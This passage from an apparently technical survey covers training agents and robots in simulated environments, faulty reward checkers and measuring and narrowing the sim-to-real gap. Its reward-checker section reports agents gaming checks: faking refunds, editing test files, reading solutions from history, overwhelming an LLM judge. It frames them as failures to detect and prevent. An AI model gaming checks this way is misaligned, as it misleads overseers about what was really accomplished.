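To test longer runs, they let agents work inside the simulator and replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. A ratio near 1 means plans made in the simulator work about as well in the real environment as plans made there.

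| Environment | Exact predictions, best untrained model with three examples | Exact predictions, trained Qwen2.5-7B | Average consistency ratio, trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% | Not applicable (one step only) |

Exact match is a harsh standard because it counts a correct reply in different words as an error. This is probably why TextWorld has a high consistency ratio despite its modest accuracy. WebShop is harder because the simulator has to invent search results for a large catalogue. With GPT-4o as the agent, WebShop's consistency ratio was only 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results.

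The averages hide some misleading successes. GPT-4o-mini solved every TextWorld puzzle in the simulator, but only 69% of its solutions worked when replayed. The simulator had been trained on a stronger agent's runs and handled a weaker agent's unusual actions poorly. In SciWorld, training the simulator on runs from four different agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Agents early in training also take unusual actions, so a simulator needs recordings of clumsy behaviour as well as skilled behaviour.

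In SciWorld and WebShop, 1,000 successful simulated runs were about as useful for training as 1,000 real ones. But the simulators had learned from tens of thousands of real runs, so a developer needs less real interaction only if they reuse the simulator many times. Training an agent to predict the environment's responses before starting reinforcement learning also improved its final results in ALFWorld and SciWorld.

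Agents could also use the simulator to check an action before taking it. A purchase in WebShop can't be undone, so agents simulated the checkout first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%.

### Executable code or a simulated world

An environment written in code takes more effort to set up than one simulated by a language model, but far less compute to run. Wang and colleagues' training used 1,024 runs per step, each with up to 20 turns, for up to 96 steps. A simulated environment would need a model call for every turn, up to nearly two million in total, whereas a database query takes almost no compute.

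A language model can simulate a wider variety of environments than code can, including any office that somebody can describe, even if nobody has written down its rules. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend using code to build environments whose rules are fixed enough to program, and a language model where the rules depend on common sense or on the open-ended variety of the web.

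Code keeps a mock environment consistent more reliably than a language model does. A database still contains a $40 refund 50 turns later, while a model simulating the environment may forget the refund or issue it again. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can keep a world consistent even with an explicit record to write to. The models received a story in instalments and had to update the record to match. GLM 5.3 Flash completed about 75% of the required items but satisfied only 57% of the requirements on cause, timing and order. All eight models did worst on causal relations. In a shop, that kind of error might mean issuing a refund before the warehouse has received the return.

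The most important difference for training is whether success can be verified. A database shows whether a refund was recorded. In some simulated set-ups, the same language model invents the tool's reply and then decides the reward, so an agent can be rewarded for a refund that never happened. The database is reliable only about the mock shop, though. If a bug in the refund tool lets customers claim twice, the database will accurately record both refunds.

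Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches by training the same models on the same tasks and tools, once in environments written in code and once with GPT-5 simulating the environment. On BFCL V3, the 8B model scored 53.8 before training, 65.9 after training in code, and 52.5 after training in simulation. The difference was smaller for the 14B model, which scored 70.2 with code and 67.7 with simulation. The advantage of code may depend on the test, since Wang and colleagues' 8B model scored only 40.0 when the Agent-World team ran it on the newer BFCL V4, no better than Qwen3-8B without this training.

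In their survey, Li and colleagues describe an experiment on OfficeBench, a test of office work, in which reinforcement learning in a simulated environment beat training in the real one. They suggest that this was because the simulator gave steadier feedback than the real software. For the refund agent, a sensible compromise is to keep money, stock and dates in a database and let a language model write the customer's messages.

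### When the reward checker is wrong

Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks honestly. Wherever it fails, it takes a shortcut, such as marking the order "refunded" without sending money. The checker wrongly accepts the shortcut on 5% of tasks, spread independently of which tasks the agent can solve. If $h$ is the honest success rate and $f$ the rate of wrong acceptance, measured success is

$$m = h + (1-h)f = 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.62$$

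The error could be larger than two points. If the checker's faults all fell on tasks the agent can't solve, measured success would be 65%. This is plausible because difficult tasks are often difficult to check.

Training makes the problem worse. An earlier version of this agent might take the shortcut in only two of its eight attempts at a task it couldn't solve. If the checker accepts both, GRPO gives them an advantage of about +1.73 and gives the six attempts that failed without it about −0.58, so the agent learns to cheat more and try less. On tasks where the checker rejects the shortcut, all eight attempts score zero and the agent learns nothing. Cheating never lowers the agent's reward, because it cheats only where it would have failed anyway. If it later finds shortcuts that the checker accepts on a quarter of its failures, its measured success rate will reach 70% even though it solves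 no more tasks legitimately.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) sets out two accounts. In one, training works despite a fair amount of checker error, and any cheating was already present in the original model. In the other, training amplifies cheating, which may then spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. The answer depends partly on whether the errors follow a pattern the agent can find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that an agent can exploit a systematic error only if it can reach whatever triggers the error. In one experiment it reviews, leaky unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

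The 5% in the example is plausible. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents and reports that, before its developers added defences, agents edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the project's history, which may contain the solution, in 4.6% to 20.5%. Adding a language model as judge doesn't remove the risk. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to overwhelm the judge with increasingly complex code in its tool calls, until the judge accepted wrong answers.

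Checkers also reject correct work. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives examples in which a valid solution earned no reward because the reference answer was wrong or a test was too specific. Wang and colleagues blame such errors for the weaker results of code-only checkers. Their 8B model scored 60.0 on BFCL V3 after training with a code checker, 55.5 with only a language model as the checker, and 65.9 with a language model that was also given the database changes.

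### Checks for the builder

Before any training, the builder should test the checker by replaying solutions already known to be right or wrong. The Gaia2 team did this by taking correct sequences of actions and altering them in ways that should or shouldn't matter. For the kettle, the checker should accept an agent that looks up the payment before the order, and one that words its reply differently. It should reject a $55 refund, a refund on the older kettle, two refunds of $40, a changed status with no payment, and an agent that claims success without doing anything. The builder can also plant a shortcut, such as a readable file containing the answer, and automatically record whether the agent uses it, as in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026).

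During training, people should read a random sample of both accepted and rejected runs. In the example, 2 of every 62 accepted runs are false. A sample of 20 accepted runs would contain no false ones about half the time, compared with about 4% of the time for a sample of 100. They should give extra attention to runs on tasks that the agent has only recently begun to pass, because new shortcuts will appear there. *Wrong the Same Way* advises checking whether the accepted wrong answers are ones the model already produces across many tasks.

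Anyone reviewing a run that wrongly passed should record why it passed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent that downloaded the test file it was supposed to write from one that put seven working tests in a new file when the instructions required an existing one. Neither should have passed, but the second case only requires making the checker stricter, while the first also requires blocking the download and removing such runs from the training data. Even a small share of cheating examples in that data can matter. *Checking the Checkers* reports that two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning after imitating examples of which only 1.2% contained cheating.

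Finally, the agent has to work on the real system, with a person in control. At first it can read real refund requests and propose tool calls while staff handle the requests as usual, so the shop can compare its proposals with what staff did. Then it can issue small refunds once an employee approves each one. The shop should measure success from its payment records, not from the agent's report or the order's status. This stage also exposes the agent to things the mock shop left out, such as expired logins, a payment service that times out after accepting the request, and a customer who bought the kettle without an account.

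## Measuring the gap between simulation and the physical world

The shop in the refund example can check its agent against payment records. A developer who trains a robot in simulation has a harder job, because there are no such records of how slippery a real cup is or how long a real motor takes to respond. The developer can compare the two worlds directly, by testing whether the simulated arm's movements and camera images match the real ones, or can run several policies in both worlds and compare their scores.

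### Four kinds of gap

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap by the part of the robot system they affect: dynamics (how things move), perception and sensing, actuation and control, and system design, which includes communication delays and safety stops. *Physical AI* sorts them into dynamics, observation, distribution and objective gaps, and counts motor errors as part of dynamics. This second scheme is handier for diagnosis because it pairs each gap with its own test. Applied to the robot fetching a cup, it looks like this:

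| Gap | Possible cause | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Wrong friction, or a motor that responds instantly in simulation | The hand overshoots or the cup slips | Send identical commands to both robots and compare the motion |
| Observation | A depth camera that gets no reading from a shiny cup | A sensible reach to the wrong place, or failures only in certain light | Compare sensor readings for matching scenes, and time the delay from camera to motor |
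| Distribution | Training with upright mugs on tidy counters only | Failures cluster on certain objects, layouts or starting positions | Score each condition separately |
| Objective | A reward checker that only tests whether the cup has left the counter | Simulated "successes" that nobody would accept in a kitchen | Compare the checker's verdicts with physical outcomes |

Better physics would not fix the last two. A perfect simulator of tidy counters still leaves a robot unprepared for a cluttered one.

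Dynamics errors occur when a simulator has the right equation but the wrong value for a parameter, such as a friction coefficient that is too high, or when it omits a physical mechanism altogether. Adjusting parameters helps only with the first kind of error. Most simulators, for example, treat a motor as producing the requested torque at once, whereas real motors lag and their gears have some play. They also simplify contact, although real friction varies with speed and a real grip can alternate between sticking and slipping.

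Developers often measure the observation gap by computing how similar simulated and real images are, for example with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images statistically. A good score is weak evidence that the simulated images are accurate enough for a robot because, as with generated video, the few pixels where a finger meets a handle barely affect the score. Sensor noise also contributes to the gap, since many simulators add random noise of a fixed size, while the error of a real depth camera changes with distance and surface.

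*Physical AI* illustrates the diagnosis with robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site, the robots approach and grasp the drawer correctly, but the pull stalls. In a simulated copy of the scene, the approach is the same and the drawer opens easily. This suggests that the fault is in the simulated drawer rather than the cameras or the grasp. Using a force-sensing gripper, the engineers find a soft-close damper that the simulation lacked. They could locate the fault because they had logs of each stage. With only a record of success or failure, they would not have known whether to model the drawer better, recalibrate a camera or try a remedy such as domain randomization, which varies the simulator during training.

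### The replay test

The direct test for a dynamics gap is to send the same commands to both robots:

1. Measure the real robot's starting state and set the simulated robot to match it.
2. Switch the policy off and send both robots the same list of commands with the same timing.
3. Record where each robot, and anything it touches, is at every step.
4. Compare the two recordings.

The policy has to be off because its commands depend on the camera images. If it were running, a slight difference between the simulated and real images would change those commands, and the developer couldn't tell whether the camera or the motor had caused the difference in motion.

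Aljalbout and colleagues give a formula for the offline replay error, which uses commands already logged on a real robot:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2$$

This is the average squared distance between the simulated and real states over $T$ steps. A developer can compute it from a log alone, before it is safe to run a new policy on the hardware. The state may mix metres with radians, so the developer must first decide how to weight each.

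Researchers can often identify the cause of a gap from the pattern of errors, but not from a single number. Suppose the real hand starts moving 80 milliseconds later than the simulated one. It trails by 4 centimetres at 0.5 metres a second, but by only 8 millimetres at 0.1 metres a second. An error in the measured starting position would be the same at both speeds, so replaying the motion at several speeds separates the two causes. The commands must also produce the physical effects the task depends on, since a grasp that never slips provides very little information about sliding friction.

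The developer should also run the same commands on the real robot several times. If two real runs end 5 millimetres apart, a simulated run that ends 5 millimetres from either is as close as anyone can expect. Long replays are hard to interpret, because once a cup tips left in one world and right in the other, everything afterwards differs. Replaying short segments, each restarted from a measured state, avoids this. Even a low replay error is evidence only about the motions tested, not about the cameras, the range of training situations or the reward checker.

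### Comparing scores across several policies

A developer who uses a simulator to choose between policies may not need it to be accurate in every detail, provided it favours the policies that work best on the real robot. To test this, the developer runs several policies in both worlds. Here is an invented example:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
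| A | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| B | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| C | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| D | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

The usual summary is the Pearson correlation between the simulated scores $x_i$ and the real scores $y_i$, where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}} = \frac{300}{\sqrt{500 \times 250}} \approx 0.85$$

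A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Even with a correlation of 0.85, success rates in the simulator are 30 percentage points too high on average, and the agent that performs best there is not the best in the physical world.

The correlation doesn't reveal the overstatement because adding the same constant to every simulated score leaves the correlation unchanged. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robot policies inside a learned world model, therefore also reports the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success. For the four policies here, that error is 30 points. Multiplying every simulated score by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation either. Based on the best-fitting line through these four policies, a 10-point improvement in simulation would mean an improvement of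 about 6 points in the kitchen.

Researchers measure ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real scores between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. The simulator misorders only A and B, whose real scores differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is $(5+5+0+0)/4 = 2.5$ points. This is low because choosing A over B lowers the real score by only 5 points.

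The correlation also depends on which policies the developer includes. Adding a policy that fails in both worlds would raise it, and with only A and B it is −1. Developers mostly choose between similar versions of one policy, and a high correlation across very different policies doesn't show that the simulator can tell such versions apart. With only four policies, the standard 95% interval around 0.85 runs from about −0.6 to almost 1.

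### How navigation policies exploited a simulator

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) introduced this use of correlation for robot navigation and named it the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. The paper argued that how well a simulator predicts real results matters more than how realistic it looks.

"Sim2Real Predictivity" trained nine navigation models in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. Each model had to drive to a given point and stop within 20 centimetres of it. The study placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts, and scanned each layout to make a virtual copy. Each model drove five routes per layout, three times each, in both the real room and its virtual copy. Of the 810 runs, the 405 real ones took 40.5 hours.

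When the simulator used the settings from a public 2019 navigation contest, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real-world success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in a different order in reality than in simulation.

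Much of the trouble came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games to make them easier to steer, while the real robot stopped on contact. In simulation, the models had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them. The route score encouraged this because it measured each step as a straight line between the step's start and end points, even if that line passed through a wall.

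Kadian and colleagues then kept the models fixed and tried the simulator with sliding on or off and with 11 levels of random motor error. The simulator matched reality best with sliding off and no motor error. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the route score, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. The zero setting is surprising because real motors do make errors. The researchers suspect that their model of those errors, taken from earlier measurements, didn't match their robot's conditions.

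The improved correlations come from the same models and rooms that the researchers used to choose the settings, so they probably overstate how well the tuned simulator would predict new models. With nine models, the 95% interval around 0.844 is already wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97. The change to sliding deserves more trust than the change to motor error because it has a physical reason. The contest settings had also ranked the model that performed best in the real world first on the route score, but only by 0.81 to 0.80, compared with 0.70 to 0.64 under the tuned settings.

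### Validating simulated tests of robot arms

Handling objects is harder to simulate than navigating around them, and an unsuitable simulation can even give the worse policy a higher score. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between results on a general simulated benchmark and results on real robots across four tasks. With simulations built to match the real set-ups, the correlation rose to 0.895.

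The most informative recent comparison is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The paper tests five VLA policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 runs in three simulators and 1,115 on a real arm. The tests changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object, and the table gives averages over these changes. Rank correlation compares only the order of the policies. The last column is derived from the paper's rankings.

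| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | MMRV | Changes for which it picked the best real policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |

The averages hide large differences between types of change. VLA-Arena exactly reproduced the real ranking when the instructions changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the lighting and image quality changed. A developer who had validated it only on reworded instructions would not have known about this failure.

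The researchers also checked whether the policies failed for the same reasons in simulation and on the real arm. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout. REALM showed the same order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects did, so a team relying on it might have focused on the wrong weakness.

Giving the policies a little training in REALM before the test raised the average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. The training gets a policy used to the simulator's images, so their unfamiliarity affects its score less, but it also made some policies worse at some tasks. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with none. The researchers found the best number by comparing with real results they already had, so the recipe still needs to be checked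 against new real trials.

The study's real-world ranking is itself uncertain. Each policy had five real runs per task for each type of change, or at most 45 per type across the nine tasks. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so two similar policies could swap places by chance.

Other teams report higher correlations. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt real scenes from a few minutes of video and combined them with a physics engine. Simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.9 with paired real trials, and 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a large real-world comparison of robot policies. The paper also reports that SIMPLER, an earlier simulator that had tracked real results well, tracks them poorly for recent general-purpose policies, so a simulator's validation can go out of date when the policies change.

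*RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a learned world model. Across eight policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the comparison took 100 hours on one H100 processor. This is striking because Jain and colleagues had found the open video models of 2025 unreliable at physical interaction. But a language model, GPT-4o, scored the generated videos. A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted success rates are right or that any single rollout is physically correct.

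A simulator that matches the physical world on task success may not match it on safety. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested household tasks with explicit safety rules, such as not spilling or tipping things, in simulation and on a physical arm. It reports partial agreement between the two and calls simulation a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems. In simulation, between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a rule, and two policies with nearly the same success rate differed by six points in how often they broke one. A team that wants to predict safety violations should therefore validate its simulator on those violations as well as on task success.

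### What a credible report contains

A report of transfer to the real world should give the number of real trials and the resulting uncertainty. Near a 50% success rate, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 trials, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between policies A and B in the example above, a developer would need about 1,560 real trials of each.

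In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) had a four-legged Spot robot search a university building for 11 kinds of object. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%, compared with 53.9% in simulation. The 95% interval for the physical success rate is about 34% to 57%, which includes the simulated rate, so the trials don't establish that there is a gap. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because the simulated tests took place in homes and involved only six kinds of object, none of them small.

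Simulated runs can reduce the number of real trials needed. *Physical AI* describes SureSim, which uses a small set of paired trials to correct a large set of simulated ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat{J}_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - S_i)$$

where $S$ and $R$ are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, in simulation and reality. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated runs, and in 50 paired trials it succeeds 46 times in simulation and 26 times in reality. The correction is −40 points, which gives an estimate of 50%. SureSim needed 20% to 25% fewer robot trials than real testing alone for an interval of similar width. The saving is modest, and the correction applies only to the policies and conditions in the paired trials.

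The final test also needs objects, rooms and trials that were not used in development. When a developer picks the version with the highest score, that score tends to overstate its real success rate, whether the trials took place on a real robot or in a learned world model. If a developer tries ten versions of a policy 20 times each, and every version truly succeeds half the time, the best will score about 67% on average. Only new trials of the chosen version can show its real success rate. A claim of "zero-shot" transfer also needs explaining. It usually means that nobody trained the policy further on the target robot, but the developer may still have used real data to tune the simulator, rebuild the scene or choose between versions.

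Finally, the report should count failures by type. In 15 of Chua and colleagues' 36 failed trials, the robot stopped at the wrong object. In 14 it ran out of time, in five it entered an off-limits area, and in two an operator stopped it as it tried to walk through a glass wall. Excluding the last seven trials raises the success rate to 50.8%, which the researchers report as a secondary figure. The raw figure is the better guide to how the robot would do in that building, because the glass walls are still there. The breakdown is more useful to the next team than either figure, since a robot that can't see glass needs a different sensor, and one that mistakes other things for a projector needs better recognition.

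## Narrowing the physical gap

Once a developer has measured a gap, they can either make the simulator more like the real setting or train a policy that copes with the differences. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend doing both. They suggest first reducing the gap as far as possible, then training for whatever remains, testing on the real robot, adjusting the simulator and retraining.

Developers can narrow the gap in some ways without improving the simulator's physics. They can run the same control software at the same rate in the virtual and real worlds, and begin with slow movements, which make motor delays and modelling errors matter less. They can also use depth images, which usually have a smaller observation gap than colour images. The robot's software may need changing too. Chua and colleagues found that motion blur and distortion from the camera's shutter made their robot miss objects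 as large as wheelie bins, so they lowered the confidence threshold of its first object detector from 0.5 to 0.3. A lower threshold also allows more false detections, and stopping at the wrong object was the most common failure in their trials.

### Fitting the simulator to measurements

System identification means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its motion matches the real robot's. It addresses the dynamics gap. The developer replays recorded commands in the simulator and looks for the settings $\xi$ (friction, mass, motor delay and so on) that minimize the replay error:

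$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}}(\xi)$$

Sometimes one measurement is enough. Suppose a cup leaves the robot's hand at 0.5 metres a second and slides 6.4 centimetres along the counter before it stops. If friction is constant, its coefficient is

$$\mu = \frac{v^2}{2gd} = \frac{0.5^2}{2 \times 9.81 \times 0.064} \approx 0.20$$

The cup's mass cancels out of this formula, so repeated slides can't measure how heavy the cup is. They also can't measure the friction between the cup and a rubber fingertip, which determines whether a grip holds. Estimating each parameter requires a test whose result depends on it.

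Aljalbout and colleagues say that system identification has repeatedly proved crucial in navigation, walking and manipulation. Recent projects repeat it after each round of real trials. Even a good fit can become inaccurate as gears wear, motors heat up and battery voltage drops.

System identification can't make up for a mechanism missing from the simulation, such as the soft-close damper in the office drawer. A damper resists more the faster the drawer moves, while simple sliding friction stays about the same. An engineer who didn't know about the damper could raise the simulated friction until the simulation matched one recorded pull. The simulated drawer would then resist slower pulls too much and faster pulls too little.

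### Learning a correction to the simulator

When no setting of the parameters fits, a developer can keep the simulator and train a network to correct its predictions:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + g_\phi(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state, and the network $g_\phi$ learns the difference between that prediction and what the real robot did. Aljalbout and colleagues call this a learned residual model. Researchers have used such models to add missing aerodynamic forces to a simulator of fast drones and to correct a simulation of a soft, air-driven arm. Other teams correct the commands instead, so that the simulated robot moves as the real one would.

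A learned correction can account for causes nobody has identified, but it is reliable only near the recorded motions. If the recordings contain only gentle pulls, the network has to extrapolate to hard ones, and reinforcement learning may find and exploit the errors, as it can in a world model. An engineer who finds the damper should add one to the simulator, because the equation for a damper also covers speeds that nobody recorded.

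### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization varies the simulator during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one setting. It can address the dynamics gap (by varying friction, mass and delays), the observation gap (by varying textures, lighting and sensor noise) and some of the distribution gap (by varying objects and layouts). It won't fix a reward checker that accepts the wrong outcome, because the same checker scores every version of the world.

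The developer chooses a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ over simulator settings, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return across it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi,\, \xi)}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \right] \right]$$

The inner part is the average return of policy $\pi$ over rollouts $\tau$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The outer part averages this return over the settings. The formula does not include the real friction value, so the method depends on the developer choosing a range of settings that includes it.

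Suppose a robot has to lift a full paper cup that weighs 3 newtons, holding it between two fingers. If each finger presses with force $N$ and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, friction can support a weight of $2\mu N$, so the cup stays up only if $N \ge 1.5/\mu$. The cup crumples if a finger presses with more than 8 newtons. The reward is 1 for delivering the cup, −10 for dropping or crushing it and 0 for leaving it alone, with 0.01 deducted for each newton of grip. Developers commonly add small penalties like this to discourage violent movements. The real friction coefficient is 0.4, but the policy cannot sense it and must settle on one grip.

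| Friction range in training | What the policy learns | Result in the real kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Grip with 3 newtons, enough for the slipperiest cup in the range | Friction supports only 2.4 newtons, and the cup slips |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Grip with 5 newtons | Friction can support 4 newtons, and the cup stays up |
| 0.05 to 1.0 | Leave the cup on the counter | Nothing breaks, and nobody gets a drink |

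In the last row, even the firmest safe grip drops every cup with friction below about 0.19. If training draws friction evenly from the range, 14% of cups are that slippery. The expected reward for lifting is then about $0.86 - 1.45 - 0.08 = -0.67$, so the policy does better by doing nothing, even though the same 8-newton grip would have worked on the real cup. This result depends on the reward as well as the range. If the penalty for a drop were 5 points instead of 10, the expected reward for lifting would be slightly above zero and the policy would lift the cup.

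Measurements can help set the range of values to randomize in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that estimate this range from real recordings, so system identification is still useful to a developer who plans to randomize. A developer who has measured a fingertip friction coefficient of 0.4, give or take 0.1, has no reason to train on cups as slippery as ice.

### From coloured blocks to a Rubik's Cube

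Domain randomization became well known through experiments on a narrow version of the observation gap. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate simple objects on a table, using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. On real camera images, its average error was about 1.5 centimetres, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp the objects. A network trained on images of a block in thousands of different patterns learns to ignore the pattern, so the simulated images didn't have to look realistic.

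OpenAI extended the idea to physics in 2018. It trained a human-like robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, varying friction, mass, motor behaviour and appearance in simulation. Training used about 100 years of simulated practice. The physical hand reached a median of 13 orientations in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. A policy trained without randomization had a median of zero. This is strong evidence that randomization helped, but a gap remained, since the randomized policy usually reached the test's limit of 50 in simulation.

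For the 2019 version, in which the hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI automated the choice of range. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that the method widens the range as the policy succeeds. The policy meets a very slippery cube only after it has learned to handle easier ones, so early training is less likely to stall. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand completed 60% of solutions that needed 15 face turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so these results measure only how well the hand manipulated the cube.

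Randomization has since become routine. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with helping four-legged robots walk over rough ground and drones beat human champions in races. Current systems usually run thousands of simulated robots in parallel on graphics processors and combine randomization with several other remedies.

### Adapting to the real robot

The training range in the example couldn't be very wide because a single grip had to suit every cup in it. A policy that can estimate friction while it acts can instead squeeze slippery cups harder and rough ones more gently, leaving alone only the cups that no safe grip would hold.

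Rapid motor adaptation, a well-known method for walking robots, gives a policy this ability in two stages:

1. In simulation, one network receives the true friction, mass and similar properties and compresses them into a short list of numbers. The policy learns to act on these numbers as well as on its observations.
2. A second network learns to estimate the same numbers from the robot's recent movements and commands, which are also available on the real robot.

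The policy's weights stay fixed on the real robot and only the estimate changes, so the robot can adjust within moments of stepping onto a slippery floor. A policy with memory can learn to do something similar without a separate network, and OpenAI reported signs of this in its Rubik's Cube hand.

This kind of adaptation addresses the dynamics gap. For the observation gap, researchers use domain adaptation, which trains the vision network to produce similar internal features for simulated and real images of the same thing.

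Both have limits. The robot has to move before it can learn anything from its movements, and it may drop the cup the first time its grip slips. It would be sensible for the robot to lift the cup a few millimetres and check the grip before carrying it across the room. The estimating network also recognizes only the kinds of variation included in its training. If no simulated drawer had a damper, the network may estimate extra weight instead when a real drawer has one, and that estimate would be wrong as soon as the drawer stopped.

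### Training on simulated and real data together

A developer who has some real demonstrations can train on them alongside the simulated ones. This can help with any of the physical gaps, because the real recordings contain true friction, true images and real rooms. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the objective for behaviour cloning as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

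where the two losses measure how badly the policy predicts the demonstrators' actions in each dataset, and $\alpha$ is the probability that a training example comes from simulation. The share $\alpha$ doesn't have to match the sizes of the datasets. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 150 real ones of similar length, drawing at random gives $\alpha \approx 0.87$. To set $\alpha$ to 0.5, the developer would show the policy each real demonstration about seven times as often as each simulated one.

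*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports one of the largest gains, across six tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) tested a gripper that turns objects in its grasp. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) had a robot put a mug on a coffee maker. These are success rates on real robots:

| Experiment | Real data only | Simulated data only | Both |
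|---|---|---|---|
| *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, six tasks | 45.3% | Not included in the comparison | 83.2% |
| *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation*, five objects | 54.0% | 32.0% | 71.3% |
| *Real2Render2Real*, π0-FAST policy | 73.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

Much of the gain in the first row comes from one task, closing a door, where the success rate rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average would have risen from 52.4% to 79.8%. In the last row, the mixture didn't help π0-FAST, a large pretrained model, but on the same task it raised the success rate of a diffusion policy, which generates movements by removing noise, from 40.0% to 86.7%. The researchers suspect π0-FAST didn't improve because they had restricted how much of it could change during training.

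Several studies have also varied the proportions of real and simulated data. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid on 100 real demonstrations per task plus either 400 or 800 simulated ones. The robot completed 28 of 60 trials (46.7%) with the smaller simulated set and 32 (53.3%) with the larger. This difference could easily be chance, since its 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Both mixtures did worse than a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone on the one task where the paper compares them. The researchers suggest that differences between the simulated and real images limited what the policy could learn from the mixture.

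In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), increasing the ratio of simulated to real data from 1:1 to 5:1 raised a diffusion policy's success rate from 0.6 to 0.8 on one task and from 0.3 to 0.5 on another. ACT, a policy that predicts short sequences of actions, scored zero on both tasks at every ratio. *RoboMIND 2.0* attributes this to the difficulty of contact-rich manipulation.

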